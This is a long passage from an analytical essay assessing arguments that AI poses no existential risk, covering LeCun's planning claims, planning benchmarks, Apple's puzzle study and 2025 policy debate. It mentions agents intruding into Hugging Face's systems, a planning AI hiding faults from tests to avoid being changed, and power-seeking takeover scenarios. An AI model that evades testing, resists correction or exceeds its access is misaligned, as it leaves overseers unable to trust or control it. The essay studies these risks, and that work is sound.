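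Conversation is a definite task, and machines have since come much further with it than Landgrebe and Smith's argument suggests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was which. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that five minutes of conversation doesn't show full generality. But chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which is hard to explain if past conversations are such a poor guide to new ones. "Full generality" also has no stated threshold, so a defender could cite any remaining mistake as proof that the limit still stands.

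The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith 2025) keeps the core argument. Its broad conclusion, that no machine will equal human intelligence in every respect, may yet be true, but line 4 would still be doubtful. Bales and colleagues note that the argument about power-seeking requires only great skill at the particular tasks that help in gaining power, not a single, unified general intelligence.

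### Form without meaning

The best-known recent version of the claim that machines understand nothing comes from people who think AI is already doing serious harm. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words it has observed, based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that language pairs form with meaning, but the training data contains only form. They also argue that people who communicate have intentions and keep a picture of their listener in mind, and that a language model does neither.

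Bender (2022) illustrates the first reason with a thought experiment about an intelligent octopus that has access only to linguistic form. In the original story, which Bender wrote with Alexander Koller in 2020, the octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to predict their replies. Then one of them, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

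Bender and Koller use the story to make two claims. The first is that the octopus does not mean anything by its messages, a claim no later chatbot could refute. The second is that the octopus will have no useful advice about the bear. They tried the bear message on GPT-2 and got useless replies, but today's chatbots answer it sensibly. Many of these chatbots were also trained on images and on feedback about whether their answers work, so "only form" describes them less well than it described the models of 2021.

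None of these arguments was originally meant to show that AI is safe. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warn that people will read meaning into a model's output and trust it. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them". They also describe how extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment forums with imaginary supporters.

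### Who gains from talk of extinction

The paper entered the debate over existential risk in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute cited it in the first footnote of its letter calling for a six-month pause. Four of the paper's authors objected. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They said such language "misattributes agency", when the people accountable are the builders (Axbom, 2023). They wanted people to address other dangers instead, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

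Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom the letter cited, also objected to how it had used her work. But she had argued that existing AI could worsen existential risks, for instance by influencing decisions about nuclear war, and told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. She could therefore worry about human survival while accepting everything the four wrote about AI's capabilities.

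In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call talk of "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity, "a ruse". They say this talk makes the people who build AI look powerful, even godlike, and distracts from harms such as the 2020 arrest of Robert Williams by Detroit police after face-recognition software wrongly identified him.

The evidence for this is mixed. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that Goudarzi (2023) reported in May, as Bender and Hanna would expect. But so did hundreds of others, including Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor. A pause would also have cost the leading companies money. As with Ng's similar charge, the motive doesn't show how large the danger is, so Bender and Hanna need a separate reason to think the warning is false.

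They base that reason largely on the claim about minds. The scenarios they mock involve "artificial minds hell-bent on turning us into paper clips". If a takeover required a mind in their sense, and language models had none, language models could not take over. This argument again relies on Searle's linking premise, and the chess program is as much a problem for that premise here.

By 2026 Bender and Hanna were making claims about performance too. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, they discussed a panel at which researchers warned about AI agents (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Bender said she thought superintelligence would never happen. She described agents as text machines that people have connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". "Text machines" may be a fair description, but "random" is wrong, because random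 actions would not have taken OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Hanna made a more useful point, that what matters is how much control people hand over, and many of the people she was criticising would agree.

### Failing when the situation is new

Critics have a better argument, based on performance. A system that has learned patterns without understanding what lies behind them may do well on familiar problems and badly on new ones. Taking power from humanity would be a very new problem. Nobody has done it, so there are no examples to learn from, and people would change their behaviour to prevent it. A system that does badly on new problems would probably fail at this one. Yann LeCun's doubts about whether language models understand the physical world support a similar argument. The linking premise is plausible here, so the remaining question is whether AI really is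 this bad at new problems.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and found that models had been relying on the clues. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, rose from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. Hanna doubts that such tests measure real work, and Bender adds that the answers may have been in the training data. Both suspicions are reasonable, but they are weaker against AI's recent solutions to open problems in mathematics, because no training data contained the answers. Even so, mathematics has fixed rules and no opponent who adapts, so success there does not guarantee success against people who are trying to switch a system off.

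If the limit is real, it offers little protection against misuse, because a person can deal with whatever is new and leave the familiar parts to the machine. A system can also fail in a new situation without becoming less capable. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. When the researchers moved it to a world with no monsters, it kept collecting shields. This was a small game and the only harm was wasted effort, but the system was still skilled at finding shields after the reason for collecting them was gone. The critics' argument holds only if a system's skills fail in new situations along with its goals. If the skills carry over and the goals do not, a capable system does something nobody wanted, which is what people who worry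 about loss of control fear.

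## The claim that language models cannot plan: Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. LeCun, who left Meta after twelve years to start his own company, thinks these warnings are nonsense. For years, one of his main reasons has been that large language models cannot plan. This is a better starting point than Searle's claim about motives, because experiments can show whether a system plans, and the premise linking planning to risk is plausible, since loss of control does require planning.

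### Imagining actions before taking them

LeCun's idea of planning starts from what he calls a world model. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. A machine with such a model can plan by predicting where various courses of action lead and choosing the one that best meets its goal.

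In his slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun gives the example of a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. He has to get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street. He calls this hierarchical planning. In an interview that March (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that nobody had yet demonstrated a machine that learned the levels of such a plan for itself.

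LeCun told Lex Fridman that language models "certainly can't plan". In his account, a model predicts one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and predicts the next. He compared this to answering a question while your mind is on something else. He also pointed out that a model does the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy or impossible, while a person thinks longer about a hard one.

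The point about computation was fair for models that answered straight away. Six months later OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers and can write more of them for harder problems. LeCun had told Fridman that systems able to plan their answers would probably appear within a few years, but he expected their design to be "extremely different" from that of existing language models. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but it seems to be a language model with further training.

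### Errors that pile up

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against generating text one token at a time. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries the same risk, independently of the others, and an answer that has gone wrong stays wrong, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

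With *e* = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concludes in his slides that such models "are doomed" and that fixing the problem would require "a major redesign".

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on *e*, and 1% is only an illustration. If *e* is one in a million, a 1,000-token answer is correct 99.9% of the time. The formula implies that answers become unreliable beyond some length, but depending on *e*, that could be a paragraph or several novels.

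*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions that the argument depends on: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption".

If errors are correlated, many more answers can be free of errors at the same error rate. At 1% per token, answers of 1,000 tokens contain ten errors on average. If the errors are independent, only 0.004% of answers contain none. But if they come in bunches of a hundred, each within a single answer, one answer in ten contains a bunch and the other 90% have no errors.

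Suppose instead that a language model can notice and correct its mistakes. If it goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and then gets back on track with probability *r* at each later step, in the long run it is on track a fraction r/(r + e) of the time. With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, that is 91%, whether after 1,000 steps or 10,000. The mistakes remain in the working, but usually only the final version of a proof or plan matters. Miranda proposes a mathematical model of this kind as an alternative to LeCun's formula, especially for systems with a checker that rejects bad steps.

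Most tokens may also matter little to whether an answer is correct. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context. If only those tokens can ruin an answer, and each has a 1% chance of doing so, a 1,000-token answer with 90 of them would be correct about 40% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single test.

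Correlated errors can also make accuracy fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes repetitive tasks on which accuracy drops abruptly, faster than it would if errors were independent. One possible reason is that mistakes already in a model's context make further mistakes more likely. In a simple version of this idea in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the failure rate at step *t* is roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where *q* is the rate when everything so far is correct and *c* is the influence of earlier errors. If both are 0.01, the failure rate climbs from 1% to 2.7% by the hundredth step. These values are made up, since the paper does not estimate *q* or *c* from data. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) also derives an exponential decline, under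 idealised assumptions, but finds that a much smaller change than the redesign LeCun calls for, splitting the work into segments with a reset between them, keeps errors from building up.

### Stacking blocks

One of LeCun's Harvard slides, headed "no planning!", cited PlanBench, a set of tests from Arizona State University. Its best-known task is Blocksworld. A model reads a description of some coloured blocks, the rules for moving them and a goal arrangement, and writes a list of moves. The model may move only one block at a time, and only if no other block is on top of it. If the blue block is on the orange one and the goal is the reverse, the model has to lift off the blue block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one. A program then checks whether the moves are legal and reach the goal.

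*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) originally reported that GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 block-stacking problems and an instruction-following version of GPT-3 solved 6.8%. It also introduced a version that replaces the names of the blocks and moves with misleading words or random strings. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, because the logic is the same, but a model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse.

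Plain language models did do much worse. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that by September 2024 the best one solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but none reached 5% on the disguised ones. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 the key to the disguise, it solved only 10%.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads this work, explains the results by saying that language models retrieve plausible plans rather than work them out. He claimed only that they cannot plan or check plans *on their own*, and he recommends pairing them with an outside program that rejects bad plans. One such pair solved 82% of a sample of the ordinary block problems. A good score therefore counts against his claim only if the model had no outside planner or checker.

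The reasoning models had no such help. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a preview of o1 within a week of its release, and it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it labeled the problem unsolvable only 27% of the time and usually wrote a full plan anyway. A conventional planner solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

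### The planning results of 2025 and 2026

The block problems in PlanBench never had more than five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder ones in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds used in the most recent International Planning Competition, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. The models got one attempt at each task, with no tools, and a separate program checked the plans. In the table, these results follow the earlier ones from PlanBench.

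| System | Test | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench, 3–5 blocks | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | PlanBench, 3–5 blocks | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | PlanBench, 3–5 blocks | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 360 competition tasks | 0 solved | 0 solved |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 competition tasks | 20 solved | 0 solved |
| GPT-5 | 360 competition tasks | 205 solved | 152 solved |
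| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 competition tasks | 245 solved | 231 solved |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 360 competition tasks | 234 solved | 234 solved |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat a winner of the competition. It also solved almost as many tasks when the researchers disguised the names, which is hard to explain by retrieval. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised the disguised puzzle, but only in four of the eight kinds of task. In the four kinds it never recognised, it solved 134 tasks with disguised names and 141 with ordinary ones.

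Gemini leads the conventional planner overall only because of two of the eight kinds of task, serving sandwiches and collecting spanners, where plans repeat the same few actions. On the other six, the planner is ahead by 181 to 156. The planner also runs on a single processor core, while the language models need banks of expensive chips. The language models are therefore less efficient, but LeCun claimed that they cannot plan.

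*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether the plans were also as short as possible. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some block problems with more than 100 blocks to put in place, and did the same when the researchers rewrote the problem as an abstract graph with no mention of blocks. It began to fail intermittently as the problems grew. However, simply digging out each block in turn and stacking it gives the shortest plan for these problems. When the researchers buried two of the needed blocks in each tower, so that this procedure no longer gave the shortest plan, the share of problems that Gemini solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%. The experiment is better evidence that a model can follow a long procedure without the mistakes LeCun's formula predicts than that it can search for a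 clever plan.

The best recent evidence for that formula comes from a puzzle that requires hardly any search. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) puts a player, a box and a goal in a straight corridor, and the player only has to walk forward and push the box to the end. GPT-5 and two other reasoning models got steadily worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. The researchers suggest that a small chance of losing count at each step compounds, just as in LeCun's formula. This looks more like a limit on counting than on forward planning, as they call it, because the only decision is how many times to write the same move. Giving the models a conventional planner helped only modestly, perhaps because they still had to describe the corridor to it correctly.

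Agents face a different planning problem because they have to find out what they can do as they go. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) measures how well they plan with very large collections of tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 77% of the time and GPT-5.4 52%. Because tools are part of the task, the scores are not evidence for or against Kambhampati's claim about models working alone. They do suggest that planning in a large, unfamiliar setting was still unreliable in mid-2026.

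Kambhampati can say that he was right about the models he tested. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, solved only 20 of the 360 tasks, and Kambhampati's group had treated o1 as a new kind of system from the start. LeCun cannot make this defense as easily, because reasoning models still write one token after another, and they write far more tokens, sometimes tens of thousands for a single problem. If *e* were 1%, a text that long would have practically no chance of ending in a correct answer, yet writing more made the models better at planning.

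These tests supply the rules, as does PlanBench, which LeCun cited when models failed it. He could object that real planning means learning from experience how the world works. That distinction is reasonable and fits his definition of a world model, but the objection would apply to PlanBench too.

### Less clever than a cat

LeCun was dismissing the danger well before these results. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). That October he gave the *Financial Times* his reasons. He said language models were "not capable of planning" and the debate about existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning, according to quotations in Business Insider. He added that regulating leading AI models now would be like regulating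 jet airliners in 1925, before they were invented, according to a copy of the interview at Today in the Markets. A year later he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the worries were "complete B.S." *Meta's Yann LeCun says worries about AI's existential threat are 'complete B.S.'* (Ha, 2024) also quotes him as first wanting to see "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat".

LeCun has himself explained what is wrong with the cat argument. He told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills and that nobody can rank two different creatures on a single scale, since an orangutan is better than a human at surviving in the forest. By the same reasoning, a machine could be worse than a cat at jumping onto a shelf but better than most people at finding flaws in software, and whether it is dangerous depends on which skills it has.

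The comparison with jets makes a different point, that people cannot make a machine safe until they know how it works. Like Ng's remark about Mars, it is partly right, since a safety engineer in 1925 would have learned little about jet engines by studying propellers. But LeCun evidently thought that some safety work could begin before the machine existed. In 2022 he published a blueprint for machines that plan, and he later explained how to make them safe while calling the debate premature.

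### Dishes and driving lessons

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better. He often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and a ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go, while no robot can do either. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers can do chess and calculus easily but have trouble with things that people do without thinking. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that millions of humanoid robots would come, but "not soon". The driverless taxis now in some American cities don't meet his standard for cars, which is to drive anywhere without human help after about as much practice as a teenager needs.

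LeCun thinks the gap comes from the training data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 20 megabytes a second its eyes have taken in around 10^15 bytes. A 2024 language model was trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, about a fiftieth as much, though a person would need 170,000 years to read it. Fridman objected that text is already compressed, so a model may learn more from a byte of text than from a byte of vision. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about the world never gets written down, because everyone already knows it.

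If LeCun is right and robots lag for decades, an AI system would still need people to repair its power stations and make its chips, which is a good reason to doubt that it could soon survive human extinction. But a system can do harm without a body, and LeCun accepts that planning need not involve the physical world. He told Fridman that a system's world could be the internet, where an action might be a search or a database query.

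### Building a machine that plans

LeCun was still calling language models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land. At Brown in April 2026 he described them as essentially a dead end and as "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He added that an agent that cannot predict the results of its actions "might be dangerous", which treats the missing ability as a source of risk. But in October 2026 he said that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and that the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the one at Hugging Face, were "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

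LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build AI with world models, which would let it plan. He said at Brown that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. In his Harvard slides, he says that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain and that we should welcome it. Since he expects AI to be able to plan eventually, his long-run confidence that AI will be safe depends on a separate argument, that the machines he wants to build can be safe by design.

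These machines would have two kinds of objective. The task objective measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which the system cannot change, add a penalty for unsafe outcomes. The system looks for the sequence of actions for which the sum of the two is lowest. If someone asks a household robot for a knife, it might consider throwing it across the room, predict that this could hurt someone, and carry it over instead. A language model learns good behaviour from examples, and LeCun notes that a string of random characters in a prompt can be enough to disrupt that behaviour. Guardrails, if they worked, would have the real advantage of applying to every plan, including plans for situations that nobody had trained for.

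But an engineer would have to write these guardrails as quantities a computer can calculate, including the one LeCun suggests, "obey humans", with its exception for orders that would hurt other humans. Russell's warning about objectives that leave things out applies equally to guardrails, and a better planner is better at finding what they leave out. The guardrails also check predicted outcomes, so they won't block a harmful plan if the world model fails to predict the harm.

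LeCun grants that designing guardrails is not simple and that nobody will have a mathematical proof that they work. He expects engineers to make them work through trial and error, as they did with the turbojet, which took decades to become as reliable as it is today. He calls it "ridiculous" to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone, because progress will be gradual and the first machines will be about as clever as a cat. If one system does go rogue, he says, other people's well-behaved systems can police it.

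Trial and error works well when failures are visible and survivable. A jet engine does not hide its faults to pass a test, but a machine that plans might, if it predicted that engineers would otherwise change it. LeCun replies that a machine would need a desire to dominate, which somebody would have to build in, and that orangutans are nearly as clever as we are but have no such desire. This is a good answer to people who think intelligence automatically brings ambition, but a weaker one to the power-seeking argument that Bales and colleagues describe. That argument does not require a desire to dominate, only a system that chooses its actions to reach a goal, which is the kind of system LeCun is trying to build.

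LeCun also agrees with his opponents that language models "are not controllable". This did not trouble him while he believed that they could not plan, and he expected the machines that could plan to have guardrails. A language model that plans well would lack those guardrails. The competition results show models planning well in puzzles whose rules are fixed and fully stated, which is still far from outwitting people who can change the rules.

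## The claim that models cannot reason: Apple's puzzle study and the summer of 2025

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models, which had done so well on planning tests, suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once a puzzle passes a certain size. The paper, by six researchers at Apple, did not discuss whether AI is dangerous, but a newspaper column that month used it to reassure readers about superintelligence. In August, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, two White House advisers declared that the predictions behind the alarm about AI had failed.

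### Four puzzles

Good scores on published maths problems can come from memory, so the researchers chose four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap places by sliding and jumping forwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World is a block-stacking problem. Adding disks, checkers, pairs or blocks makes a puzzle bigger without changing its rules. A program checked every move.

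Most of the experiments compared two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, with versions that answer without thinking at length. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The plain versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, four checkers of each colour in the checkers puzzle (24 moves), and only three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves).

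Some details were odder than the collapse. As the puzzles neared the size at which a model failed, it wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of room for more. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This is a hedged "not with this method" claim. They also said their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

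### How long an answer the Tower of Hanoi demands

To move *n* disks, a player has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1.

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three disks takes at least 7 moves, and one with ten disks takes at least 1,023. Each new disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, while the method stays the same.

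*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the study had partly measured how much text a model can output. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, and the models could use at most 64,000. The table shows this calculation, along with the chance of a perfect answer from a hypothetical model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time.

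| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the move list | Chance of no mistake at 99.5% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

On these figures, a 13-disk answer could not fit into 64,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped everything above 12 disks from their revised version. But the limit doesn't explain failure at eight disks, where the list needs only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models choose to stop, and quotes one output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but it is a poor explanation for most of them. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, whereas a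 model that stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list.

The last column of the table suggests a better version of the objection. A model that slips once in 200 moves would usually solve the five-disk puzzle and almost always fail the ten-disk one, even though its reasoning is the same on both. This is LeCun's formula again, and its assumption that one error ruins the answer holds here, because the checking program rejects any list with an illegal move in it. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results. A first slip around move 40 implies an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, whereas Claude solved it nearly every time. The models must have been making more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles.

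Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, though he ran few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so this shows only that the models knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues replied that a student who can get an integral from software has not shown that they understand integration. Their objection is fair, but by then the dispute was about what to call reasoning. Both sides could agree that the models knew the method but couldn't work through the steps themselves for very long.

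### A boat that was too small

The mistake in River Crossing was simpler. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but not for six or more. The original study used a three-person boat for six or more pairs and counted it as a failure when models did not solve these impossible puzzles. The revised version uses fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their main finding still stands because the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

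Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two, so the early collapse does not seem to be a general fact about reasoning models. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs in a boat for four. These are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others a pair at a time, which takes 197 similar crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences work, so the number of pairs was a bad measure of difficulty in this puzzle.

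The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let Gemini make a few moves at a time, starting each time from the current position, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule. The researchers also confirmed that models write less when a puzzle is beyond them. They tested one model, with ten attempts per puzzle, which is enough to confirm that performance collapses but not to show exactly where.

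### Knowing what to do and doing it

A model that knows the method may still fail because it makes mistakes carrying out the steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without any reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

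Part of the reason was that earlier errors made new ones more likely. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no more resistant. Reasoning before answering removed this effect. DeepSeek's V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went back to the Tower of Hanoi that November and solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a model that saw only the current position. For every move they collected answers until one was ahead of all others by *k* votes, and they threw out badly formatted answers, because a slip in format often goes with a slip in thought. If a single answer is right with probability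 *p*, and the wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the whole run would have about a 34% chance of having no mistakes. A lead of four would raise that to 99%. Relatively small models without long reasoning were good enough.

This shows that a high error rate in one model need not limit a system built from many copies. It isn't evidence that a model could have organised the work itself, because people had decided how to split the task into steps. The Apple study tested models working alone in one long stretch, and few people who worry about AI expect a dangerous system to work that way.

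### Taking comfort from the study

Christopher Mims wrote about the Apple study in The Wall Street Journal under the title "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon", according to Mind Matters. In the column, which MindBlog's *AI ‘The Illusion of Thinking’* (2025) reprints, he tells readers who are nervous about AI that a growing number of researchers don't believe the talk of superintelligence. Mims says that a precocious child could solve these puzzles with a little instruction. That is true of the small ones, but a child writing out 255 moves without pegs to look at would probably make a mistake too.

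His column was more careful than its title. He quoted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who expected that practice might soon overcome the limits, and he ended by calling overestimation of AI one of the technology's biggest dangers. The column therefore supports the claim that dangerous AI is not coming soon, and warns about overestimating AI instead. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that existential risk is not a pressing problem because AI companies are not very close to systems that could threaten us, but adds that the companies must eventually face the problem.

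### GPT-5 and the White House

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many commentators took it as a sign that AI progress was stalling. OpenAI was partly responsible for this reaction. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying that the term was not useful (Goldman 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). Altman also admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes the verdict on the model itself to flawed reasoning and short memories.

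There was evidence for that view. On the running-total test, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go, while the next best model completed 432. Sinha and colleagues use a version of LeCun's formula to explain why such a gain can feel small. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps, but a user who asks short questions would hardly notice the difference.

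On August 9, two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said they had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become godlike. He said the leading models were instead bunched together, kept overtaking one another and were specialising in different things. He did not deny that AI was improving, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as saying that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser on AI, went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

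Sacks had good evidence that no company had yet taken off on its own, and the summer of 2025 counts against those who had predicted that one would. But his conclusion depends on the premise that AI is dangerous only if one company races ahead. People can misuse AI without that happening, and AI could gain power without it in two of the ways that Bales and colleagues describe, through large numbers of merely competent systems or through people handing power over. They also list close competition among the reasons somebody might rush to build a dangerous system, so the fact that reassured Sacks may make one sort of catastrophe more likely, though it makes another less likely.

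Krishnan's remark is about timing. If AGI is not imminent, people have longer to prepare for it, which is good news, but the danger is no less real. One disappointing product also could not prove that AGI is not imminent, because a company chooses which model to release and what to call it. That summer, OpenAI had a stronger reasoning model that it had not released.

The two men's policies predated GPT-5. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped to write, came out in July and called for removing rules that slow AI companies down and for selling American AI abroad. The claim that AGI is far off supports the case for exports, since a chip sold today would be obsolete by the time AGI arrived, but it gives much less support to opposing safety rules for models already in use. Sacks also worried about political bias in AI. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian'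 Not Existential* sets out the Republican case that state laws would force such bias into models, and that the country needs a single federal standard instead. By November Sacks, like Ng, was making a claim about motives. He attributed public dislike of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

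### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

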